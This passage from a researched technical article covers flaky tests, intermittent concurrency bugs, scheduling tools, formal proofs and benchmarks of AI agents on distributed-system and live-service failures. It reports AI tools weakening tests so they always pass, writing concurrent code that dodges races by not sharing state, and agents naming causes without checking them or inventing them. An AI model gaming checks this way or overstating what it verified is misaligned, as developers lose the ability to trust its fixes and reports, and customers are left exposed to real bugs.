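The fault behind a flaky test can be in the test or in the product. In the server example, the fault is in the test, because two seconds is not always enough. The shared table is part of the product, a data warehouse system called Hive. It made several of Hive's tests fail occasionally, and the developers fixed this by adding a lock to Hive itself. If they had only rerun the tests, the same error could have reached users.

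In the Apache sample, 38 of the 161 repairs (24%) changed the product's code as well as the test, and 94% of those fixed a bug in the product. So roughly one repaired flaky test in five led developers to a product bug. Some were repeatable bugs that an unstable test happened to catch. The product itself caused the unstable behaviour in 10 of the 32 thread races.

One in five is a rough figure. It may be too low because the team left out changes that concerned only the product, so it would miss a fix for a race condition if a developer found the problem through a flaky test but described the change as a product fix. But the team also studied only repaired tests, and developers have more reason to repair a flaky test once they suspect a real bug, so the figure may instead be too high. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) describes most flaky tests as false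 alarms, which is consistent with this figure, and warns that others come from sporadic bugs that might cause failures in production.

Companies may not know what share of their own flaky tests come from real bugs. When a reader of Google's testing blog asked about Google's share, Google (2016) answered that it kept no accurate count and saw flakiness mostly as a testing issue.

*A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), which draws on interviews with developers, describes a case similar to the double charge. After a customer complained, one developer reran the test for the faulty feature several times and reproduced the bug. The test looked like any other flaky test, but a real bug was causing its failures.

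### How common flaky failures are

The best-known industrial figures come from Google and are about ten years old. Luo and colleagues obtained one of the first. Over 15 months, Google's test system recorded an average of 1.6 million test failures a day, and flaky tests caused 4.56% of them. Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so a team releasing a new version could expect about 15 flaky results.

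Micco also looked at cases where a passing test started to fail, which is when a team would suspect a new bug. About 84% of these changes involved a flaky test. This is much higher than the 4.56% because a test that is really broken fails on every run until someone repairs the code, so it adds many failures to the total but only one change from pass to fail.

The count of flaky tests also depends on how long the tests are observed. In a later post, Google reported that about 63,000 of its tests, or less than 2%, had a flaky run in one week. That count would usually miss a test that fails once a month. Google also found that larger tests were more likely to be flaky, and a test of the billing company's queue, workers and database together would be large.

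More recent figures suggest that the problem persists. Google reported in 2024 that flaky failures caused 3.5% of its automated test pipeline's runs to fail, according to *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026). *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examines 10,000 builds (compiled versions) of the Chromium web browser from 2022. Every build had at least one flaky test, and the average build had 178. The paper also describes RootFinder, a Microsoft tool that looks for the cause of a flaky test by comparing the logs and timing of its passing and failing runs.

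In a survey for *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 77% of developers called flaky tests time-consuming, because the failures are hard to reproduce. CloudBees, which sells software for testing and releasing code, cites a 2024 case study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, or about an hour in a 40-hour week.

Many developers ignore failures in flaky tests. Micco wrote that this was quite common at Google even when the failures were legitimate. Developers there could mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A separate tool removed the flakiest tests from release decisions and filed a bug report about them. Micco warned that removing them "could easily mask a real race condition".

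### What reruns and filters miss

Haben and colleagues measured how many real faults such shortcuts can hide. When a Chromium test fails, the test system runs it up to five more times. If it passes on any of these runs, the system labels it flaky and doesn't let it block the build. If it fails every time, the system reports a fault. Of the 10,000 builds they studied, 2,415 had at least one test that failed every time.

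In 1,766 of the 2,415 broken builds (73%), every test that revealed a fault was flaky in some other build. If the Chromium team had ignored all tests that were ever flaky, it would have had no warning about those builds.

Reruns take time, so several research teams have trained programs to recognise flaky tests from the words in their code. Haben and colleagues trained one on the first 8,000 builds and tried it on the failures in the last 2,000. Its flaky labels were correct 99.2% of the time, but it also labelled 76.2% of the failures from real faults as flaky. The set had 94 flaky failures for every one caused by a real fault, so a program that labelled every failure flaky would have been right 98.9% of the time while missing every fault.

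The team then trained the program on individual failures instead of tests, and added each test's running time and history:

| Training data | Real failures labelled flaky | Flaky failures labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Words in flaky and stable tests | 76.2% | 1.1% |
| Words in tests, for each failure | 20.3% | 8.7% |
| The same, with running time and history | 42.3% | 1.3% |

The second version misses far fewer faults, but it raises false alarms on 8.7% of the flaky failures. That is nearly 19,000 false alarms, compared with 2,320 failures from real faults. Developers who had to check them all would probably soon ignore this program too.

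In this study, a failure counts as real only if the test fails on every rerun, so the results cover only repeatable faults. An intermittent bug almost always counts as flakiness. After the billing company's test had failed once, the chance of it failing five reruns in a row would be about 1 in 130,000, so under Chromium's rules the double charge would almost never block a build.

One Chromium test shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. It checks that the browser can print an oversized image without crashing. The test timed out after 31 seconds on its first run and passed in 15 seconds on its second, so the system labelled it flaky. The developers found that the test needs so much memory that the graphics process sometimes runs out and crashes. The test may use too much memory, or some users might see the same crash. Nobody knows how many of the study's 1.8 million flaky failures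 came from intermittent bugs in the browser.

Kowalczyk and colleagues ranked tests at Apple by how often their results changed from version to version. They reduced flakiness by 44% and lost less than 1% of fault detection, according to Haben and colleagues. A company that uses a test's history carefully may therefore miss few repeatable faults, though a missed intermittent bug could easily go unnoticed in such a figure.

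Reruns can also help diagnose flaky tests if they change one condition at a time. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) describes a system that retries a failed test three times, first under the same conditions, then with the clock moved forward, and then on a different machine. If the test passes under the same conditions, the likely cause is randomness or a race condition. If it passes only on the other machine, it probably depends on test order or other shared data. The system identifies 90% of flaky failures automatically. At the billing company, the first retry would probably pass, which would suggest a race condition but wouldn't show whether it was in the test or in the workers.

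A test's code may not show whether the test is flaky. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to identify flaky tests from the test code alone, and the best result was only slightly better than guessing. The researchers reviewed 50 flaky tests themselves and concluded that people often need more context too. For example, a test may call a helper function whose side effects are not visible in the test.

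### Repairs that remove the cause and repairs that hide it

Luo and colleagues checked whether each repair for the three main causes made the test fully stable or only less likely to fail:

| Repair | Tests | Made stable | Made less likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until a condition is true | 42 | 23 | 19 |
| Add or lengthen a fixed pause | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other repairs for asynchronous work | 12 | 9 | 3 |
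| Any repair for a thread race | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Any repair for test order | 19 | 19 | 0 |

A fixed pause never solved the problem, because a slow enough machine can always take longer. It also wastes time when the work finishes early. Waiting until the server is ready is much better. Most of the waits that didn't fully work had a time limit, which stops a test from hanging forever but can still make it fail on a very slow machine.

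The perfect record for thread races is surprising, since many of the concurrency bugs that Lu and colleagues studied had a faulty patch first. The results probably differ because Luo and colleagues looked only at the last repair of each test, so they would have missed earlier failed attempts.

A change that makes a flaky test stable doesn't always fix the product. If the billing company changed its test to use one worker, the test would pass every time and customers would still pay twice. A database rule that forbids a second successful charge would fix both the test and the product. Sorting a list before checking it is a proper repair if the order doesn't matter to users, because the fault is then in the test, but it hides a bug if the product is supposed to return the list in a particular order.

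Language models now make such repairs too. *FlakyGuard* ran for six months on Uber's Go repository, which has over 100 million lines of code. It tried to repair 1,115 flaky tests, reproduced the failure in 798 and produced repairs for 380. Developers accepted 197 repairs, or about 18% of the tests attempted. The tool used OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current models would probably repair more.

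FlakyGuard's instructions allow the model to change only test code. This is sensible because a bad edit to a test can't change how the product behaves, but it also prevents the tool from repairing a race condition in the product. FlakyGuard accepts a repair when the test passes on every rerun, normally 1,000 of them. A patch that stops the test from detecting the bug would also pass this check.

In one of Uber's tests, the product starts an update in the background, and the test sometimes ends before the update happens. FlakyGuard made the test wait for the update, which removes the cause of the intermittent failures. Given the test without the product code, the model instead changed the test to treat the update as optional. The test then passed every time, but it would also have passed if the product had never made the update, which is the bug the test was meant to catch. Uber's developers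 said they did not want repairs like this.

Developers also accepted a more doubtful fix from FlakyGuard. A loop in the product repeats a request at regular intervals until it is cancelled. If the cancellation and the next interval arrive together, Go picks one at random, so the loop sometimes makes an extra request. FlakyGuard lengthened the interval in the test so that the cancellation always came first. The test is now stable, but the product can presumably still make the extra request. This is probably harmless if the request only fetches data, but it would matter if the request charged a card.

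FlakyGuard also dropped the 317 tests whose failures it couldn't reproduce. Some of those failures are probably among the rarest, which a company would have the most trouble finding by other means.

### Flaky tests written by AI

AI agents also write new tests, and if many of these are flaky, real intermittent failures become harder to notice. In *Beyond Test Presence* (July 2026), Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues searched Python test files from open-source projects for patterns that often make tests flaky, such as random numbers, fixed pauses and file access. They found an average of 0.41 such patterns per file in a random sample of files written by agents and 0.30 in those written by people.

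The agents' tests used more random numbers and file access than people's tests did. This is weak evidence that agents write flakier tests, because the figures come from reading the code rather than running it, and a test that opens a file can be stable. The agents also used slightly fewer fixed pauses, so the comparison gives no reason to think their tests have more timing problems.

Berndt and colleagues did run the tests in their study of databases. They had GPT-4o and Mistral Large, two models from 2024, extend the test suites of SAP HANA, a proprietary database system, and three open-source ones. They then ran both the existing tests and the new ones 30 times each. The table shows how many were flaky, counting only those model-written tests that passed:

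| Database | Existing tests | Model-written tests |
|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 11 of 3,451 (0.32%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 5 of 1,110 (0.45%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 10 of 179,050 (0.006%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 89 of 158,385 (0.06%) |

The models' tests were flakier on three of the four systems, but the numbers are small. Thirty runs also miss many tests that rarely fail, so the true rates are probably higher.

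Most of these flaky tests would not help anyone find a bug. In 72 of the 115, the model had written a test that relied on the database returning rows in an order it does not guarantee. Only nine involved concurrency. Current models may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

The models also copied flakiness from existing tests. Berndt and colleagues added a check that fails half the time to those tests, then asked the models to write more. For MySQL, 42% of GPT-4o's new tests and 58% of Mistral's contained the faulty check. For SAP HANA, the figures were 69% and 78%. The researchers suspect that the models relied more on the example tests for SAP HANA because its private code was not in their training data. They advise developers to repair flaky tests before asking a model to write new ones, which probably matters most for companies with private code.

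## How to check a fix for an intermittent bug

Suppose an agent patches the billing workers to stop the double charges, and the company's test passes. If the bug made that test fail once in 100 runs, the old code would also have passed 99% of the time, so one passing run is almost no evidence that the patch works. The company can repeat the test many times, but for rare bugs, controlling the timing that triggers the failure usually takes less effort.

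### The number of clean runs

Let q be the probability that the unfixed code fails on one run. If the runs are independent, the unfixed code passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the patch changed nothing, this probability has to be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − q), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

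n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For small q, this is about 3/q:

| Failure rate q | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The company's test of 1,000 invoices fails on about one run in ten, so checking a fix takes about 30 clean runs. For a ten-minute test that fails once in 1,000 runs, the same check would take about 3,000 clean runs, or three weeks on one machine.

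The 95% is the chance of catching a patch that did nothing. Patches that only make the failure rarer, like some of the faulty patches Lu and colleagues found in Mozilla, are harder to catch. If a patch lowers q from 0.01 to 0.001, it passes all 299 runs about 74% of the time. The formula also covers only the bug being tested, so bounding the overall failure rate takes a separate calculation.

### Load, hardware and logging

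The failure rate q depends on the test and the setup it runs on. A slow database lengthens the time between reading an invoice's status and updating it, so the workers collide more often. On a machine with one processor core, the workers take turns and may almost never collide.

Testers often add heavy load to make intermittent bugs appear, but this doesn't always work. In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues ran six programs with known concurrency bugs a million times each under heavy load, and three of the bugs never appeared. To see why, the team marked 20 events in one program, which allowed 168 pairs of events. Heavy load produced at most 20% of the pairs, and no new ones after 8,192 runs. Most of the later runs evidently repeated earlier timings.

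Logging can raise or lower q. A log line between the read and the update gives the workers more time to collide, but if both workers have to wait for the same log file, they may stop colliding. *Race Directed Random Testing of Concurrent Programs* (2008) warns that tracking every access to shared memory can prevent a race from showing up. If an agent's patch adds logging and the double charges stop, the logging may be the only reason.

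The company should run both the old code and the patched code on the same machine, with the same load and logging. If the old code fails ten times and the patched code never fails in 1,000 runs of each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If neither fails, the company can't tell from the test whether the patch works.

### Recording and replaying a failure

A record-and-replay tool logs whatever can differ between runs, such as the order in which threads ran, clock readings and incoming messages. It then feeds the same values back to the program, so the program fails the same way every time. The tool has to be running when the failure happens, and recording slows the program down, which can change q.

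Replay is very useful for finding the cause of a bug. It can also expose a patch that only adds a delay, because the tool can force the workers to run in the recorded order however long the delay is, and the customer still pays twice. If the patch adds a lock instead, the replay can't follow the recording, because the lock stops the second worker from reading the invoice at the recorded moment. This suggests the lock works, but the replay tests only one of the many orders in which the workers could run.

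### Searching the possible orders

Normally the operating system decides which thread runs next. *Finding and reproducing heisenbugs in concurrent programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes CHESS, a tool that makes these decisions itself and systematically tries the possible orders.

Suppose the billing company writes a test in which two workers handle one invoice, and each takes 20 steps that could affect the other. The steps can interleave in about 138 billion ways. CHESS first tries orders with few *preemptions*, which are points where the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. Only 40 orders have at most one preemption, and 762 have at most two.

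The double charge requires one preemption. The scheduler interrupts the first worker just after it reads "unpaid", lets the second worker process the invoice, and then resumes the first, which charges the card again. The 40 controlled runs cover every order with at most one preemption, so they are certain to reveal the fault. It would take almost 30,000 ordinary one-invoice runs to have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the patched code passes all 40 controlled runs, none of those orders can cause a double charge in that test.

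This guarantee doesn't cover other inputs or orders with more preemptions, and the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of threads and steps. The tool must also control everything that affects the order, but the company's workers are separate programs, and the order depends on whose request the database handles first. To use a thread scheduler, the company would have to run both workers as threads in one program, with a simple stand-in for the database.

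### Random schedules with a guarantee

For larger programs, Burckhardt and colleagues randomly choose the order in which threads run. Their scheduler, PCT, makes far fewer random choices than one that flips a coin at every step. With coin flips, a bug that appears only when one thread finishes 50 steps before another starts would be found only if the coin landed the same way 50 times in a row.

PCT relies on a bug's *depth*, the smallest number of ordering constraints that is enough to trigger it. The double charge has depth 2, because each worker has to read the status before the other updates it. For a program with n threads and k steps, PCT looks for a bug of depth d as follows:

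1. It gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.
2. It picks d − 1 steps at random. When the program reaches one of them, the thread that is running drops to a very low priority.

With n threads, the one that must be held back at the start gets the lowest initial priority with probability 1/n. Each of the d − 1 priority changes falls on the right step, out of k, with probability 1/k. Multiplying these probabilities gives each run at least a 1/(n·k^(d−1)) chance of triggering the bug. The team kept k manageable by counting only steps in which threads can affect each other.

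| Program | n | k | d | Failure rate under heavy load | Guaranteed with PCT | Measured with PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splash-FFT | 2 | 791 | 1 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-LU | 2 | 1,517 | 1 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| Splash-Barnes | 2 | 7,917 | 1 | 0.74% | 50% | 49.2% |
| Pbzip2 | 4 | 1,981 | 2 | 0 | 0.01% | 70.1% |
| Work-stealing queue | 2 | 1,488 | 2 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Dryad | 5 | 9,631 | 2 | 0 | 0.002% | 16.4% |

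For Dryad, a Microsoft system for processing data on many machines, the guaranteed minimum chance of triggering the bug in one run is 1/(5 × 9,631), or about 1 in 48,000. At that rate, a tester would need about 144,000 clean runs for 95% confidence in a fix, compared with 17 at the measured rate. The measured rate is higher because the guarantee describes the worst case, and real programs often have several ways to trigger the same bug.

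In the company's one-invoice test, n is 2 and k is 40, so PCT triggers the double charge on at least one run in 80. Running the test 239 times gives a 95% chance of seeing it. The systematic search needed 40 runs, but random scheduling seems to cope better with larger programs. CHESS took about 1,000 runs to find the Dryad bug, compared with 35 for PCT.

PCT also makes the repeated-run formula more trustworthy. It draws new random numbers for each run, so the runs are independent, and the failure rate doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. A developer can repeat a failure by running the test again with the same random seed and inputs.

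Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT) has trouble with threads that wait by repeatedly checking a value, because a high-priority thread can keep checking forever while the thread that would change the value never runs. PCT occasionally lowers the priority of such waiting threads, which is why its detection rate on the Splash-Barnes program falls slightly below the guaranteed minimum. The tester also has to supply inputs that reach the faulty code and a check that detects the failure.

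### Simulating the whole system

Deterministic simulation applies the same idea to several services at once. The billing company would run its workers, queue and database inside a simulator that controls the clock, the network, the disks and all random numbers. One seed determines the whole run, so engineers can repeat any failure by reusing its seed. The simulator can also crash a worker between charging a card and writing "paid", or delay the card processor's response without anyone having to wait.

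Every component has to get its time and messages from the simulator, and changing an existing system to do this takes a lot of work. The card processor belongs to another company, so it needs a stand-in. The results are only reliable if the stand-ins behave like the real components. For example, if the simulated queue always delivers each invoice once, the workers never collide in the simulation, whether or not the fix works.

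A seed that failed before the patch may produce different timing afterwards, because the patched program takes different steps. The company should therefore try many new seeds as well as the old one. Being able to repeat a run doesn't establish how many seeds are enough. *Randomized Testing of Distributed Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ozkan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this question for programs that communicate by messages. The paper's tool found bugs in the distributed systems Zookeeper and Cassandra.

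### Race detectors

Race detectors, such as the sanitizers used at Google, can report uncoordinated use of shared memory on any run that reaches it, even if the run gives the right answer. Many of the races they report are harmless. *Race Directed Random Testing of Concurrent Programs* therefore uses each report to direct a random scheduler, which tests whether the race is real and whether it can cause an error.

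A race detector that reports nothing is weak evidence that a patch works. Suppose the workers were threads that shared an invoice's status in memory, and an agent's patch took a lock for the read, released it, and took the same lock again for the update. The detector would report nothing, because the lock protects every access. But both workers could still read "unpaid" before either wrote "paid". A correct patch has to hold the lock from the read until after the update.

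### REINS and an agent that steers the scheduler

Random schedulers have no information about which of a program's many steps matter. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) uses a language model to work this out. The system first runs the program ten times and records which threads use which shared variables, and under which locks. An agent then reads the relevant code and suggests possible bugs. For each one, it writes a short plan that lists a few events in a particular order and any values that variables must have. The scheduler holds threads back to follow the plan and chooses at random everywhere else.

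One bug it found was in SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. SpiderMonkey keeps a list of loaded code blocks and a separate flag for whether the list has anything in it. If the flag is off, SpiderMonkey skips a safety check on memory access. One thread could remove the last block and pause before turning the flag off. Another thread could then add a block and turn the flag on. When the first thread resumed, it would turn the flag off even though the list now had a block in it.

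The agent's first plan produced this order, but the program didn't crash, because the second thread soon added another block and corrected the flag. The agent revised the plan so that the second thread would access memory while the flag was wrong, and the program crashed. Developers have since fixed this bug and two others that REINS found in SpiderMonkey. REINS also found three bugs in another Mozilla project, and the team has reported them.

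REINS reports whether each run followed the plan, which also matters when checking a patch, because fifty clean runs are weak evidence of a fix if the dangerous order never occurred. A new lock may have made that order impossible, or the scheduler may have failed to produce it, so someone has to check the code to find out which.

On 52 small programs with one bug each, REINS found 48 bugs, while the two best existing tools found 47 and 46. Zhang and colleagues then gave each tool five hours on each of 75 larger programs, with 1,500 deliberately inserted bugs in total:

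| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| REINS, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 769 |
| SURW | 731 |
| RFF | 645 |
| PCT, depth 10 | 489 |
| Random choice at every step | 439 |
| PCT, depth 3 | 413 |

REINS's lead over SURW is small, and the team ran each tool only once. The 75 programs are variants of 15 originals, and REINS was the sole leader on six of those. It did worse where a variable had to reach an unusual value. The other tools sometimes produced that value by trying far more orders. PCT ranked low despite its guaranteed minimum, so such a guarantee doesn't make a method the best in practice.

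The structure around the model clearly helped. On five variants of one program, REINS found 68 of 100 bugs, while the same model with only the plan format and the scheduler found 46, and random choice found 30. But REINS used up to 153 million input tokens per program, most of them cached. Even the best tool found only about half of the 1,500 bugs, partly because each program ran with a single input. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that a program is safe.

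REINS works on C and C++ programs and detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into the code). A double charge is none of these, so the billing company would have to add an assertion that no invoice has more than one successful charge. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) similarly points out that software that breaks its own implicit rules rarely fails in a way that automated tools detect.

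### How CONCUR grades concurrent code

A benchmark can use controlled scheduling too. In *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), models write small concurrent programs in Java, and the tool Java PathFinder explores the possible thread orders instead of running a test a few times. The benchmark has 115 problems, 43 from a textbook and 72 variations on them. To keep the search manageable, the problems specify few threads and repetitions, and the tool stops at a time limit or at ten times the depth of the reference solution.

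GPT-5 solved 77% of the problems on its first attempt, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 68% and Gemini 3 Pro at 66%. Six of GPT-5's programs had race conditions and two could deadlock. These models are no longer current, and the order below GPT-5 is uncertain. The benchmark counts a program as wrong if Java PathFinder itself breaks down, which accounts for 15 of Opus 4.1's 37 failures.

Huang and colleagues also reviewed 115 passing programs from across all the models and found nine wrong. Four passed the wrong values between threads, and two had no real interaction between threads. In one example, each thread made its own copy of an object that the threads should have shared, so no race could occur. An agent could "fix" the double charge in the same way by giving each worker its own copy of the invoice status. The race on the shared status would disappear, but both workers would charge the card.

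Java PathFinder can catch wrong results only if the program contains assertions about them. It also misses livelocks, in which threads keep reacting to each other without making progress, and any error beyond its limits. CONCUR leaves out problems that involve databases, so it has no task quite like the billing service. CONCUR does show that benchmark builders can grade concurrent code repeatably without dropping the bugs that depend on timing.

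### Proof instead of testing

A mathematical proof can cover every input and every order of events, so the number of test runs no longer matters. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 existing fuzz-test programs exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. A small, trusted program checked each proof. The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

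These proofs treat each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a RISC-V processor, so they don't cover concurrency, where operations can happen in different orders. A proof of the same property wouldn't rule out the double charge either, since a worker that charges a customer twice exits normally. The company would need to prove that no invoice ever has two successful charges, whatever order the workers run in.

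Other recent proofs cover more than crashes. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). A computer checks the proofs, which run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of definitions and specifications on which the proofs rest.

Trying to write a proof can also expose race conditions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express an agent toolkit's code in formal languages. This led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a formal verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs but warn that a proof applies only to the model and specification it uses.

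At the billing company, an agent could model the two workers and prove that no customer pays twice. But if the agent assumed in the model that the queue delivers each invoice only once, the real service could still charge a customer twice even though the proof was correct.

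## How AI agents do on concurrency, distributed-system and live-service failures

Several research teams have turned race conditions, failures between machines and live outages into repeatable tests for AI agents. Agents solve fewer of these problems than ordinary benchmark tasks. They can often write a good fix once they know the cause, but they have trouble finding the cause and checking that the fix worked.

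### Race conditions in small programs

*An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes ConFixAgent, which repairs concurrency bugs in Java programs without a human bug report. It uses Java PathFinder, the tool that grades CONCUR, to find a thread order that makes the program fail. It then keeps the code through which threads could affect each other and removes most of the rest. A language model gets up to five attempts to write a patch from the shortened code and the failure report. The team accepted a patch if the patched program ran correctly 100 times with random thread orders and a manual review found that it still did its job.

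ConFixAgent repaired 76% of 43 bugs on average. SWE-agent, a general coding agent that received the same kind of failure report, repaired 40%. When ConFixAgent's model was given the full program, the repair rate fell to 62%, so irrelevant code seems to make these bugs harder to fix.

These rates are a poor guide to current agents, because both systems used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024. The programs were also small, with 36 of the 43 under 300 lines. Running each patch 100 times is a lenient check, since a patch that still fails on 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing all 100. The team left out bugs that Java PathFinder couldn't reproduce, which may well include some of the hardest.

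### Distributed bugs with and without evidence

Yan and colleagues tested ten models on the 60 distributed-system bugs in DDBench. Each model attempted each bug twice, once with only a description of the symptom and once with added evidence, such as logs, stack traces or notes on the relevant code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote this evidence, usually in a few hundred words, and was not allowed to include the fix or point directly to it.

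The team divided the bugs into three tiers by how much of the system an agent has to think about to find the cause. The table gives the average share of bugs that the ten models fixed:

| What the diagnosis involves | Bugs | Symptom only | With added evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination and timing across processes | 31 | 31.0% | 50.0% |
| The state of several processes | 15 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
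| One process and the input that triggers the bug | 14 | 67.9% | 77.1% |

Six of the models had published scores on SWE-bench Verified, all within a 7-point range from 73.8% to 80.8%. On DDBench's 31 hardest bugs, the same six models, given only the symptom, scored from 9.7% (GLM 4.7) to 51.6% (Opus 4.6), a range of about 42 points.

The sample is too small to take these scores at face value. Each bug is worth about three points, and Opus 4.6's score has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 by one bug. The team found statistically significant differences in six of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, and five of those six involve GLM 4.7. Without GLM 4.7, the scores span 23 points.

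Opus 4.6 and GLM 5 are 3 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 22.6 points apart on DDBench. Scores bunch together near the top of any benchmark, but this doesn't explain the whole difference, because Opus 4.6's lead is also larger on DDBench when measured in odds. Its odds of success are 1.2 times GLM 5's on SWE-bench Verified and 2.6 times GLM 5's on DDBench.

The added evidence helped every model on the hardest bugs, and some weaker models gained the most. GLM 4.7's score rose from 9.7% to 48.4%, higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the evidence. The effect was largest for races, deadlocks and similar hazards, where the average score rose from 30% to 75%. Only four of the 31 bugs were of this kind, but the result is plausible because a stack trace or a race detector's report can show the conflict directly. The average score for bugs in coordination and recovery between machines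 rose much less, from 27.7% to 39.2%.

Good logs may therefore matter more to the billing company than the choice of model. If the logs show both workers reading "unpaid" for the same invoice within a few milliseconds of each other, an agent has most of what it needs to fix the double charge.

### True evidence that points the wrong way

Accurate evidence can also mislead an agent. In one DDBench bug, a thread that copies data from the Kvrocks database to other machines got stuck while writing to the network, which caused disk usage on the main machine to grow past 512 MB. The added evidence correctly reported this growth, but 512 MB is also the default size limit for the database's log of recent writes. Opus 4.6 followed up this coincidence and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code instead of repairing the stuck thread.

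Yan and colleagues suggest that evidence is most likely to mislead when it is many causal steps from the fault. For example, a bank statement with two charges is many steps from the code that reads the invoice's status. Across the 310 paired attempts on the hardest bugs, the evidence turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since each model had only one attempt under each condition.

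### Correct diagnoses without enough evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having checked it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, injected 754 faults into two applications running on Kubernetes, a system that runs and restarts programs across many machines. They recorded what each diagnostic tool would show, so every agent could investigate the same incident. For each fault, they listed the facts an investigator would need to confirm the cause.

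GPT-5 correctly identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. But in 33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other, it did so without collecting all the necessary facts, so nearly half of its correct diagnoses were partly guesses. The team manually checked 100 such investigations by three models. In 73, the agent saw a telling log message and stopped before checking the configuration or resource behind it. In 22, the evidence was still consistent with other causes. In the other five, the agent had established the cause in a valid way that the team's list of necessary facts didn't include.

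Guesses like these work when one symptom nearly always has the same cause, so they work badly for failures such as the double charge, which several different bugs could cause. On TrainTicket, the larger of the two applications, GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy faults but none of the hard ones, which slow the system down while its components can still look healthy. The best of the eleven models diagnosed 29% of the hard faults.

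Some models invent causes. In ORCA-bench, agents have to explain failures from recorded data, and 195 of the cases contain no fault. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weakest model on that benchmark gave an implausible, invented cause in 40% of its reports.

Agents that investigate longer don't reliably score higher. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for a similar test, ITBench-AA, which deducts points for naming extra, wrong causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47%.

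### Live services with unrelated noise

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on running services instead of recordings. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. For each of 90 problems, the benchmark injects one or more faults into an application with simulated users. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades with nine yes-or-no questions. The agent then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy. The grading model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

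Real services always have small problems that have nothing to do with the main failure. The team simulated these by adding two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a program that briefly restarts or some lost network traffic. The table shows success rates without and with this noise:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
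| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

Noise lowered the diagnosis scores of the three stronger combinations by about ten points. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

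Repair rates mostly held steady, partly because agents can fix a service without knowing why it failed. After a wrong diagnosis, the repair still succeeded 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, and sometimes it applied a standard remedy that happened to work. At the billing company, an agent could stop the double charges by switching off the second worker, but they would return as soon as someone switched it on again for a busy month.

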